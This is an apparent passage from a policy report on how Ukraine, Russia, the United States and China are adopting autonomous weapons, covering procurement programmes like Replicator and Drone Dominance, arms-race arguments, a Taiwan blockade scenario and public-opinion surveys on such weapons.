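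Each side responded to the other's countermeasures. When Russia jammed Ukrainian drones, Ukraine bought terminal guidance, and when Russia began hunting the drones' pilots, Ukraine looked for ways to move them or do without them. In Richardson's terms, each country is reacting to the other, but to its jamming and attacks on pilots rather than its autonomous drones. A Russian promise not to build autonomous weapons would therefore do little to reduce Ukraine's need for them while the jamming continued.

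### What the war leaves unknown

A government that fears for its country's survival will accept risks that it would refuse in peacetime. Ukraine's behaviour is therefore better evidence of what states do under pressure than of what Poland or Japan would buy next year. A state at peace has time for testing, voters who may object, and no fresh combat footage for training its software. It also can't be sure that terminal guidance will cope with its enemy's jammers, so it might want autonomous search as insurance earlier than Ukraine did.

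The front in Ukraine also suits these weapons unusually well. It has moved slowly, and many civilians have fled the land on either side of it, so an operator can sometimes assume that anyone there is a soldier. That assumption would quickly fail in a city. Autonomy might look easier and less objectionable when the targets are ships and radars rather than men in trenches.

Secrecy makes the public evidence uneven. Ukrainian investigators take apart Russian drones and publish what they find, while Russia's findings about Ukrainian drones reach outsiders less often and are trusted less. Ukraine encrypts its targeting software partly so that captured drones reveal little. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone operating autonomously may leave no operator's log or video. Successful autonomous attacks are therefore harder to detect than failed ones that leave a computer behind.

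The end of the fighting will also test whether Ukraine prefers to keep human control over targeting. The drone rules that it relaxed are due to return three months after martial law ends, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence simplifies regulations for using UAVs*. By then the country will have cheap autonomous software and tens of thousands of trained pilots, but much less need for either. If the ministry still requires a person to approve each target, and has not already let the army attack without that approval, that will be better evidence of its preferences than anything it did during the war.

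## How the United States and China are fielding autonomous weapons

Ukraine and Russia chose their drones during a war, but the United States and China are at peace with each other and can take years to decide what to buy. Their budgets and orders are fairly good evidence of what they want, because money spent on drones can't be spent on anything else. Deliveries are evidence of what they can do. There is a wide gap between what the United States wants and what it can do. China publishes much less about its budgets, orders and deliveries.

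### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced the Replicator Initiative. It was to give American forces "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems cheap enough to lose ("attritable") within 18 to 24 months. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in mass, by which she meant its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people.

Replicator was a response to a real need. According to *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, war games suggest that the United States could lose dozens of ships in a war over Taiwan and run out of long-range munitions within a week. Each Long Range Anti-Ship Missile takes two years to build and costs $3 million. The Pentagon could buy about 30 Switchblades for the same money, but these loitering munitions, which made up most of what Replicator delivered, have a much shorter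 range and a much smaller warhead.

Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. Two officials who had worked on the programme blamed bureaucracy when interviewed for *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study. Hicks had wanted to move quickly without creating a new organisation, so Replicator had no separate budget line and spent money that belonged to the army, navy and air force. The services then insisted on using their existing contracts, which were slow. A committee of officers from the services chose the aircraft, and some members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office managed the Switchblade aircraft and another managed its warhead.

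A Switchblade drone costs about $100,000, over 100 times as much as most expendable drones in Ukraine. It also performed poorly there because limited early testing left it unprepared for Russian jamming. Steckler adds that American industry was too weak to produce drones in large numbers, and that units received drones without any doctrine for using them.

The Pentagon dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and gave its work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), according to Defense One (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* had reported a string of test failures that September (DroneXL, 2026).

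Replicator would not have produced thousands of autonomous weapons even if it had met its target. The Belfer Center judges that the Switchblade is probably semi-autonomous, because an operator gives it a target. The Altius-600M, also chosen for Replicator, can reportedly find and strike armoured vehicles by itself. But the Belfer Center, though otherwise optimistic about Replicator, thought that fully autonomous weapons fit for defending Taiwan were at least five years away. So the programme's failure mostly shows how hard the Pentagon found it to buy cheap drones of any kind. Nothing in Steckler's account suggests that moral objections to autonomy slowed the programme, though officials explaining a failure may prefer to blame procedures over their own decisions.

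### Eight barriers

Steckler, a former army aviation officer, identified eight barriers that slow the adoption of autonomous drones. He drew on his own service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, academics and people in the defence industry. He then asked what would happen to these barriers in an all-out war with a rival such as China.

| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
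|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones can't carry the computers that the best software needs | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Helicopter units treated drones as assistants | Persists at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' contracts | Speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress makes the air force keep an old drone it wants to retire | Among the first to fall |
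| Industrial challenges | American drones depend on Chinese batteries and rare earths | Output rises, but some parts remain unavailable |
| Testing requirements | A robot helicopter first flew in 2013 and got clearance for operations in 2019 | Faster, though weapons must still meet a minimum standard |
| Integration | A warship captain put off installing AI software while fighting the Houthis in Yemen | Still complex, however urgent the need |
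| Oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to strike | Loosens, but people still approve the use of force |

Industrial capacity looks like the hardest of these problems to fix. Chinese drones make up 90 per cent of the American commercial drone market. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American weapons can't use Chinese components. American factory workers also earn roughly ten times as much as Ukrainian factory workers. A war would bring in money, but the United States still couldn't build a battery industry in a month.

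Steckler's best example of military culture comes from his own career. In 2014 the US Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that the Apache could handle, so some units left their drones behind when they went to war. The army kept pairing them until 2025, and Steckler's squadron won an award in 2021 partly for its commitment to the practice. An army can therefore field a drone for a decade even if its soldiers have little use for it, so fielding is weaker evidence of need than it seems.

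Most of the eight barriers are constraints. Oversight and culture are partly preferences, since commanders may want to keep control of force even when software could take over. But a study of barriers rests on the assumption that the army wants the technology, so we can't use it to judge how much the army wants it. Steckler also defines autonomy much more broadly than choosing targets, including drones that navigate and carry out missions by themselves.

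He concludes that a major war would reduce most but not all of the barriers, and that by then it might be too late. American industry had two years to prepare before the United States entered the Second World War. More recently, Ukraine waited 15 months for its first F-16 fighters after the United States agreed to send them, and several more months before it could use them well.

In the assurance game, a state that can't quickly copy its rival's weapons has to be surer of the rival's restraint before holding back itself. Slow procurement therefore gives the United States a reason to start early, even though it also delays the weapons.

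### What the Pentagon asked for and what it may get

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG in the 2027 fiscal year, up from $226 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this appears to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

Much less of that money is for autonomy than the headlines suggest. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of it:

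| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defence against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutions and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, which means getting drones to work together, accounts for about 8 per cent. Some of the drones in the first row may also choose their own targets, but DAWG's systems are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many.

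Bookkeeping also explains part of the increase. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together all the department's unmanned efforts for the first time. The money would be spread over five years, according to an analyst in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. That would be about $10.7 billion a year. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026 alone. The two figures probably cover different things, but the real growth is far smaller than the jump from $226 million to $54.6 billion suggests.

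Congress may not approve the request. The administration put all but $1 billion of it into a reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but by September that bill seemed increasingly likely to fail. DAWG's director, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, said he didn't know how much money he would get and feared losing momentum, according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for DAWG in its bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft adds $3 billion, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Either amount would be several times what DAWG received in 2026 but a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted.

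The funding request was tied to missile defence and the president's other priorities, and the Senate committee says it wants more of the drone money in the regular budget. Legislators seem to be holding the money back for these reasons rather than because they object to autonomous weapons, and a single vote could remove this political constraint.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has raised the possibility of giving up some "exquisite" weapons, meaning very advanced and expensive ones, to pay for cheap autonomous ones if Congress refuses extra money (Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). That choice would be better evidence of the Pentagon's preferences than its request for funding. A department gives up little by asking for extra money, but an air force that gave up fighters for drones would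 show that it valued the drones more.

### Drone Dominance and LUCAS

Drone Dominance, launched in late 2025 with about $1 billion, is the Pentagon's programme for small attack drones, while DAWG handles larger ones. Companies in Drone Dominance compete in contests called Gauntlets, where military operators fly and score their drones. Twenty-five firms entered the first in February 2026, and the Pentagon ordered 30,000 drones from the winners. After the second, in September, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 more, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026).

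The programme has done better than Replicator, but its target has fallen. The Pentagon first spoke of about 340,000 drones, in a statement that Air University reproduces. In later testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, the target was more than 200,000 by January 2028, about 40 per cent lower. Roblin (2026) reported in August, in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, that component shortages had also slowed deliveries from the first winners. The Pentagon hopes to cut the price from $5,000 to about $3,000 as orders grow.

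A fibre-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner won the first contest in the Pentagon's flagship drone competition, scoring 99.3 out of 100. Its fibre-optic link let a human stay in control despite jamming. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, describes the drones it intends to field by 2027 as "artificial intelligence-enabled". That could mean only terminal guidance to a target a human has chosen, so the description doesn't commit the Pentagon to drones that choose their own targets.

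American industry can move fast when the design is simple. In summer 2025 SpektreWorks, a company that Steckler reports may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). The company's engineers had developed this long-range attack drone by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed. Less than a year after the contract, the United States was using LUCAS in combat against Iran.

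US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has said that LUCAS drones "operate autonomously". But if LUCAS works like an ordinary Shahed, which flies to preset coordinates, it isn't an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

Software has also sped up the choice of targets. In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days with help from Maven, a system that searches images and other data for things to attack. An official said its capacity rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and to 5,000 once Anthropic's model Claude was added. If 50 officers each worked eight hours a day reviewing 5,000 targets, they would have less than five minutes for each one. As long as people can keep up that pace, the Pentagon can get much of the speed expected from autonomous weapons while people still make the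 final decision. It therefore has less need for autonomous weapons, except where jamming cuts operators off from the weapon.

The Pentagon is also developing large, costly uncrewed ships and jets. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* describes a missile-armed ship up to 200 feet long, for which the navy sought $1.1 billion in 2026. These larger craft can carry better sensors and computers than a $5,000 quadcopter, so Steckler expects many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones.

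### A new command and fewer testers

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate service. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is also creating career paths for specialists in autonomy. If Legro is right about military culture, this may matter more in the long run than any single order for drones.

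The command still needs Congress to approve its start-up money, and Defense One's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026) reported doubts about the bill that would provide it. But according to Vincent, the November memo that set a deadline of October 2027 says the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act. His determination to go ahead without Congress is better evidence of demand than the announcement of the command.

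While building up its drone forces, the Pentagon has shrunk the office that tests whether weapons work. A memo in May 2025 cut the office's staff by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent, according to Steckler. Hegseth justified the cuts as a way to save money and remove duplicated work. The cuts let the Pentagon field weapons faster, but they also make it more likely that a weapon's faults will first appear in combat.

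Two former heads of testing warned that the force could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Steckler also argues that less testing could backfire, because soldiers avoid weapons they don't trust. The captain who put off the AI update during a fight made a reasonable choice if nobody had shown him that it worked. Under the rule for when a state builds, skipping tests lowers the budgeted cost but raises the harm from failures, and it may lower the weapon's value if crews leave it switched off.

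### China's "intelligentized" war

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe their modernisation in three stages: mechanisation, "informatization" (linking forces through networks) and "intelligentization" (using AI throughout). China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In its October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan, the Communist Party called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent forces, and of ways to counter them.

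In an intelligentized war, each side would use AI to make sense of data, find weak points in the enemy's forces and decide faster than the enemy. Drones and robots would do more of the fighting. China could achieve much of this with better command software and well-coordinated remote-controlled drones, so autonomous weapons would be useful under the doctrine but not strictly necessary.

At its military parade in September 2025, China showed uncrewed combat aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters, large underwater drones and four-legged ground robots. The same month it exhibited an old J-6 fighter converted into a drone. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, which would coordinate among themselves.

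A parade shows that a vehicle exists and that the government wants foreigners to see it, but not whether its software works, how many units have the vehicle or who selects the targets. The swarm may need only one soldier because the drones choose their own targets, or because they divide up targets that the soldier has approved. Reuters reported in October 2025, from patents, research papers and procurement notices, that the PLA wanted AI to help drones recognise and track targets with little human help. Procurement notices are better evidence of demand than a parade, though they don't prove delivery. The clearest case of a Chinese weapon that chooses its own targets is still the older Harpy, which China bought from Israel.

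Industrial capacity limits China much less than it limits the United States. Chinese companies make over 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones, as well as many of the parts that American firms struggle to replace. Chinese military writers mostly describe weaknesses in software and organisation. In the dozens of Chinese journal articles that Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), writers worried that AI systems were hard to trust and test, that networks could fail or come under attack, and that the PLA managed its data badly. These complaints are fairly credible, because officers writing in Chinese for colleagues have little reason to invent weaknesses for foreigners, though they may exaggerate problems to win research money.

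The PLA also has little experience of war, having last fought a major one in 1979, against Vietnam. Its leaders have complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation or cope with the unexpected. American forces can try out their drones against Iran, while China has to rely on exercises and lessons from other countries' wars.

Central control could make China either more or less willing to field autonomous weapons. In *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* (2025), Timothy Heath of the RAND Corporation argues that the PLA exists mainly to keep the Communist Party in power, and that commanders have to share authority with political officers. A party that doesn't trust its officers to act alone might not trust machines to do so either, or it might prefer machines because they follow their programs and have no political ambitions. In April 2025 the PLA's newspaper argued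 that AI should support commanders, not replace them. That is consistent with distrust of machines, although the newspaper may have been discussing headquarters software more than drones.

### Who is reacting to whom?

The best evidence that one side's weapons changed the other's plans would be a decision-maker who names the rival's weapon as the reason, or a programme that changes soon after the rival reveals something. A few cases come close:

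| What came first | What followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| China's growing fleet and missile force | Replicator | Hicks gave it as the reason |
| Iran's Shahed drone | LUCAS | Engineers copied the Shahed |
| The drone war in Ukraine | The Autonomous Warfare Command and the 2027 request | Officials cited Ukraine |
| American plans from 2014 to stay ahead through AI and autonomy | Chinese interest in intelligentized war | Chinese strategists studied the plans |
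| Chinese sanctions on the American drone maker Skydio in 2024 | Skydio rationed its batteries | The company said so |

In the first case, the United States reacted more to China's ships and missiles than to its autonomous weapons. Similarly, each side in Ukraine reacted to the other's jamming. If China had promised not to build autonomous weapons, Hicks would still have had to deal with its ships and missiles.

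American officials have learned most openly from other countries' wars. Marks worried about keeping up because of what he had seen in Ukraine and the Middle East, where an enemy can attack a $2 billion ship with a $100,000 drone. Hegseth also drew on Ukraine when he announced the new command. Iran's Shahed drone is the clearest example of a weapon that one country copied from another.

The fourth case is the best evidence of China reacting to American work on autonomous weapons. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the researcher Elsa Kania found that Chinese strategists paid close attention to the Pentagon's plans. But they were also deeply impressed when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a human champion at the board game Go in 2016, so they might have become interested in military AI without the Pentagon's example. Some Chinese combat drones also closely resemble American ones, but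 the PLA might have wanted combat drones anyway and copied the shape to save design work.

More recently, Steckler mentions reports that China is training soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", including corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting flaws in its algorithms. China has also developed high-power microwave weapons against drones. These measures look like responses to foreign drones, though the war in Ukraine may have prompted them as much as Replicator did.

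The Belfer Center expected Replicator to worsen the security dilemma and perhaps set off an arms race in autonomous weapons, in which China's factories would give it the advantage. Replicator delivered too little to test this forecast, and China was already building up its drone forces when the programme began. There is no clear evidence in any of these cases that one side's autonomous weapon led the other to build its own.

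### Is it an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argues that military competition in AI isn't an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in arms or military spending that comes from rivalry between states. Military spending on AI was growing, but it was a tiny part of defence budgets. He also compares AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which armed forces use for many tasks and would adopt even without a rival.

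Scharre worries that fear of falling behind will lead armed forces to cut corners on safety, and that people will lose their role in decisions as machines get faster. Hegseth justified the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office as a way to save money and improve efficiency, so although they look like an example of the first danger, they aren't clear evidence that competition with China was the cause.

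Spending has changed since 2021. The Pentagon requested $75 billion for drones and defences against them, or 5 per cent of its $1.5 trillion budget request. But the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy is only 0.3 per cent of that request. The Senate committee's draft provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, or about 0.6 per cent of the draft's total. Scharre's point about small shares would still hold for autonomy, and for drones too if Congress follows that draft.

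Total defence spending doesn't show whether the United States and China are in an arms race in autonomous weapons. In the Dutch simulation of rival states, an arms race meant that either state's defence spending rose by more than half within five years. China's official defence budget, which leaves out some spending, rose by about 41 per cent from 2020 to 2025, short of that threshold. The American request for 2027 was 42 per cent higher than the year before. If Congress approved it, the United States would come close to the threshold in a single year, but much of the increase would go to missile defence, shipbuilding and other things unrelated to Chinese drones.

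One reply to Scharre is that budgets are a bad measure of a race in software. An army could turn thousands of piloted drones into autonomous weapons with a cheap update that would not appear in any budget table. If each side were preparing such an update because it feared the other would install one first, that would deserve to be called an arms race even if spending stayed flat. But a race defined this way would be nearly impossible to detect, so people could claim that one was happening whatever the evidence.

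The United States and China are not yet clearly in an arms race in autonomous weapons. They have a broad military rivalry and both are rapidly adopting drones, but there is little evidence that either is responding to the other's autonomous weapons. That could change quickly if either side fielded large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets and made sure the other knew.

### Why a blockade of Taiwan would be different

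A government that owns autonomous weapons won't necessarily use them in every crisis. A Belfer Center report compares two ways China might try to take Taiwan. In one, an invasion, China would jam satellites and radio links from the start. The Center considers fully autonomous weapons necessary in that case, because American weapons would need to keep fighting without instructions.

In a blockade, China would try to pressure Taiwan without starting a war. It might call the operation a customs inspection and have its coast guard stop merchant ships near Taiwan's ports. The Belfer Center thinks an American president would be unlikely to authorise fully autonomous weapons in this case. An attack on the wrong ship could start the war both governments were trying to avoid.

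Suppose an autonomous drone has a 1 per cent chance on each patrol of sinking a coast guard ship by mistake, which would start a war. If the president puts the harm of that war at 1,000, each patrol has an expected harm of 10. The president keeps the drone out of the area if its advantage over a piloted one is worth only 1. During an invasion the war has already begun, so the same mistake might do harm worth 20, and the expected harm falls to 0.2. Heavy jamming might also raise the drone's advantage to 6, and the president would now send it.

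Better software could reduce the chance of a mistake, but according to the report, leaders would want to decide for themselves whether China had crossed a red line and how to respond, even if the drone never misidentified a ship. The right response would depend on what they were trying to signal that day, so nobody could program it in advance. This preference for human control depends on the mission, and the report predicts that the same government would want autonomy in an invasion.

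Lack of need is another reason to hold back. The American response to a blockade would probably consist of surveillance, escorting merchant ships and perhaps a counter-blockade, and according to the report, fully autonomous weapons offer no clear advantage in any of these. So if the United States held back in a blockade, we couldn't be sure that fear of escalation was the reason.

The United States could use drones as a tripwire by announcing that they would automatically attack any Chinese vessel that entered Taiwanese waters. In theory, the threat is more believable if nobody can call the drones back. But China couldn't tell whether American commanders had given the software that authority, so it might test the threat with a series of small steps.

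According to the report, American commanders might still use semi-autonomous weapons under close supervision, or advanced mines. The Hammerhead, a mine under development, listens for ships and launches a homing torpedo at a hostile one, much like the old CAPTOR. Such a mine is an odd exception for leaders who don't trust a machine to decide when to use force. Perhaps they would find it less provocative because it stays in one place and the other side can avoid the area.

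This is a forecast of what presidents would do, and a real one might be more reckless or more cautious. A blockade could also quickly become an invasion. Chinese warships supporting the blockade would already be east of Taiwan, so the United States would have less warning. A president who had kept the drones under human control would then have to decide whether to let them operate without it, possibly after jamming had already cut some of the communication links.

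## Surveys and war games on whether rivals' behaviour changes minds

The forecast that an American president would keep autonomous weapons out of a blockade of Taiwan is a guess about how a person would weigh danger against advantage. Researchers can roughly test such guesses by describing an invented situation to people and changing one detail at a time. In Ukraine, by contrast, need, money and software all changed together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. In a survey experiment, a randomly chosen half of the respondents might read an extra sentence saying that other countries are already building a weapon. If that half supports the weapon more than the other half does, by more than chance would explain, the extra sentence caused the difference.

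### How firm is public opposition?

When the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013, a majority opposed them. To test how firm this opposition was, Horowitz put a version of her question to a convenience sample of Americans, people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the country. Among respondents given no context, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Other respondents first read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they were or weren't more effective than the alternatives, or that other countries were developing them.

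Horowitz (2016) explains in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support for the weapons rose when they seemed more necessary. He went further in a lecture that The Colgate Maroon-News covered in *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, telling students that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that America's adversaries already have the technology.

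Carpenter thought that he had led his respondents to the answer. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on a political science blog, she compared his scenarios to asking people about torture while assuming that a bomb is ticking and that torture works. None of his scenarios had the weapons going haywire or killing civilians. She also pointed out that half of the respondents stayed opposed even after reading that the weapons were necessary and effective. (That is no lower than the 48 per cent at the start, but Horowitz asked about building the weapons and about using them in separate experiments, so the two figures may not be comparable.)

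Horowitz replied that he had left out the unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed autonomous weapons without them. If favourable scenarios had changed no one's mind, that would have been strong evidence of a deep objection.

Carpenter is right that Horowitz's experiment can't show what the public would think after a real debate, in which campaigners would describe the accidents. But to find out how many people would object to a weapon even if it worked, a researcher has to ask them to assume that it works, which is close to what Horowitz did.

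### When other countries build first

Later polls give a better idea of how much a rival's behaviour matters. Gallup interviewed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). It found 39 per cent in favour of developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent against. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent when Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed them first. Strong support rose from 12 to 25 per cent.

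In August 2018, an online poll of 2,000 people by the think tank Brookings found lower support than the 2025 poll but almost the same shift. Support for developing AI for warfare was 30 per cent, a figure that *Adopting AI* (2023) cites, and rose to 45 per cent if adversaries were already developing such weapons.

If nobody in the Gallup poll moved the other way, the public divides like this:

| Position on American development | Share |
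|---|---|
| In favour whether or not others build first | 39% |
| In favour only if others build first | 14% |
| Against either way | 32% |
| Undecided | 15% |

The 14 per cent respond to a rival as a state would in an assurance game, by building when the other side does. Some of the 39 per cent probably reasoned the same way, supporting the weapons because they assumed that China was already building them. Gallup's first question didn't say that other countries were holding back, and 87 per cent of respondents thought a foreign government was at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI within 20 years. Pollsters would learn more by asking people to suppose that China had verifiably given up the weapons.

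A rival's weapons could change people's minds through fear or by weakening a taboo, and polls about adversaries can't separate the two. An experiment with 2,500 Americans, reported in *AI on the Battlefield?*, comes closer to doing so. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals or allies were already developing them. Fear of attack can't easily explain the effect of allies' weapons, which pose no threat. Perhaps people conclude that a weapon must be acceptable if friendly democracies are building it, or that it must work. The paper puts more weight on security, and respondents who saw more competition from other countries were also more supportive.

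Competition didn't reduce respondents' support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. This fits both games of restraint and building, since in each a state would rather that neither side had the weapon than that both did. It could also mean that respondents hadn't noticed any conflict between arming and negotiating. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, which tested different arguments about an arms race on Americans in 2018, concluded that anyone warning about the dangers of such a race has to explain the trade-offs between policies.

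Many Americans also distinguish between developing a weapon and fielding it. A February 2026 poll, described in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), found that 21 per cent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent wanted research without deployment. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to support deployment (35 against 16 per cent). Research without deployment, which is close to China's 2018 position in Geneva, may be popular because it seems to avoid the choice between fielding the weapons and giving them up. But a country with a finished weapon in the laboratory doesn't look very restrained to a rival.

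### Scruples or error rates

*Algorithmic Aversion?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, reports the clearest experiment on preference and constraint. In June 2022 the researchers gave 999 Americans a story about a United Nations force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force has learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can send either a drone whose pilot chooses the target or one whose software does. Respondents said which drone they would prefer. The researchers randomly varied what respondents read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

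With no information about risk, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The paper gives the other results as odds ratios. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone are the share who chose it divided by the share who didn't, so 7 per cent means odds of 7/93, or 0.075. Respondents who read that both drones were equally likely to hit civilians had about twice those odds, or 0.15, which corresponds to a share of 13 per cent. The same arithmetic gives approximate shares for the other groups:

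| What respondents read about the risk to civilians | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | About 61% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 66% |

When the two drones carried equal risk, nearly nine in ten respondents chose the one with a human pilot. They had to pick one or the other, so even a faint dislike of the autonomous drone was enough to decide their answer, and the result doesn't show a strong preference for human control. When the autonomous drone was modestly more accurate, roughly half of them switched to it. In terms of the rule for when a state builds, most people attached some normative cost to the autonomous drone, but for many of them a small reduction in civilian deaths outweighed it.

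The last third or so behaved differently. A much larger accuracy advantage won over hardly any more of them than a modest one did, and the difference between the last two groups could be chance. If people's objections had varied smoothly from weak to strong, the larger advantage should have won over many more. Those who still objected may do so on principle, or they may not have believed that software could be so accurate.

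Many people seem to have disbelieved the risk figures they were given. Another 300 Americans, who read the story without any risk figures, guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent. In the main experiment, people who had read nothing about risk and chose the piloted drone mostly cited the danger of errors. Some objected on principle, including one who wrote that killing by drone "needs to be done by human hands".

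Campaigners often put the principled objection in terms of dignity. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) cites a 2024 warning by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that remote weapons reduce people "to data points". But in another survey for *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 71 per cent of 1,037 Americans saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and by a piloted one, although 41 per cent thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. More than half expected it to be harder to hold someone responsible for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred. In the main experiment, telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths didn't make them any more favourable to the autonomous drone.

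Moral conviction and concern about errors can also go together. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, sort people by whether their view is a moral conviction and whether it concerns the weapon itself or its results. Someone may be morally certain that autonomous weapons are wrong because they would kill civilians, but support them with equal certainty if the weapons turned out to save civilians. In two large American surveys, Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was widespread but that some opposition depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians, so people who object on moral grounds may not have ruled the weapons out permanently.

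### China and other countries

Most of these respondents were American, and the story about Boko Haram might have made autonomous weapons more attractive because the targets were terrorists. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues checked both problems in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, with respondents in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of errors changed opinions in a similar way in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive than the others.

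The broadest recent survey also found relatively high support in China. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan, Finland and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI (*Beyond Killer Robots*, 2026). A system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating on a scale from 1 to 7 fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, at 3.89. The question called it a "defense system", which may have raised its ratings.

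An earlier Ipsos poll asked people in 26 countries about using weapons that select and attack targets by themselves "in war", and 61 per cent were opposed. Opposition was 60 per cent in China and 52 per cent in the United States, so the Chinese public didn't look unusually permissive then. Indians were the most favourable, with 50 per cent in support and 37 per cent against. Attitudes in China may have changed since, but the questions were worded too differently for us to tell.

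Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who thought it morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions were less likely to accept the fully autonomous system. But whether people thought AI was good for society predicted their acceptance about four times as strongly. People with a more favourable view of military force were also more supportive of military AI overall. A general shift in attitudes to AI or war could therefore plausibly lead people to accept autonomous weapons.

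Distrust of a particular rival was only weakly linked to support for military AI. In Finland, which borders Russia, each one-point drop in trust in Russia on a seven-point scale was associated with about 0.05 points more support. The most distrustful Finns would therefore be only about 0.3 points more supportive than the most trusting, other things being equal. Germany, Italy and Spain showed similar patterns, while trust in China had no clear effect in any country, including Taiwan.

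This is consistent with the polls in which a rival's weapons raised support by 15 points. People can distrust Russia for years without thinking about its drones, but a question that mentions a rival's weapons brings them to mind. Jungherr and colleagues also found that people who saw more danger in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, which may reflect a security dilemma. These people may have thought that something so dangerous shouldn't belong only to the enemy. But they may simply have thought that AI was important, for good and ill, and the survey can't distinguish these explanations.

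Neither Russia nor Ukraine was among the nine countries. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise weapons that their government is developing, even in an online survey.

### Officers, cadets and officials

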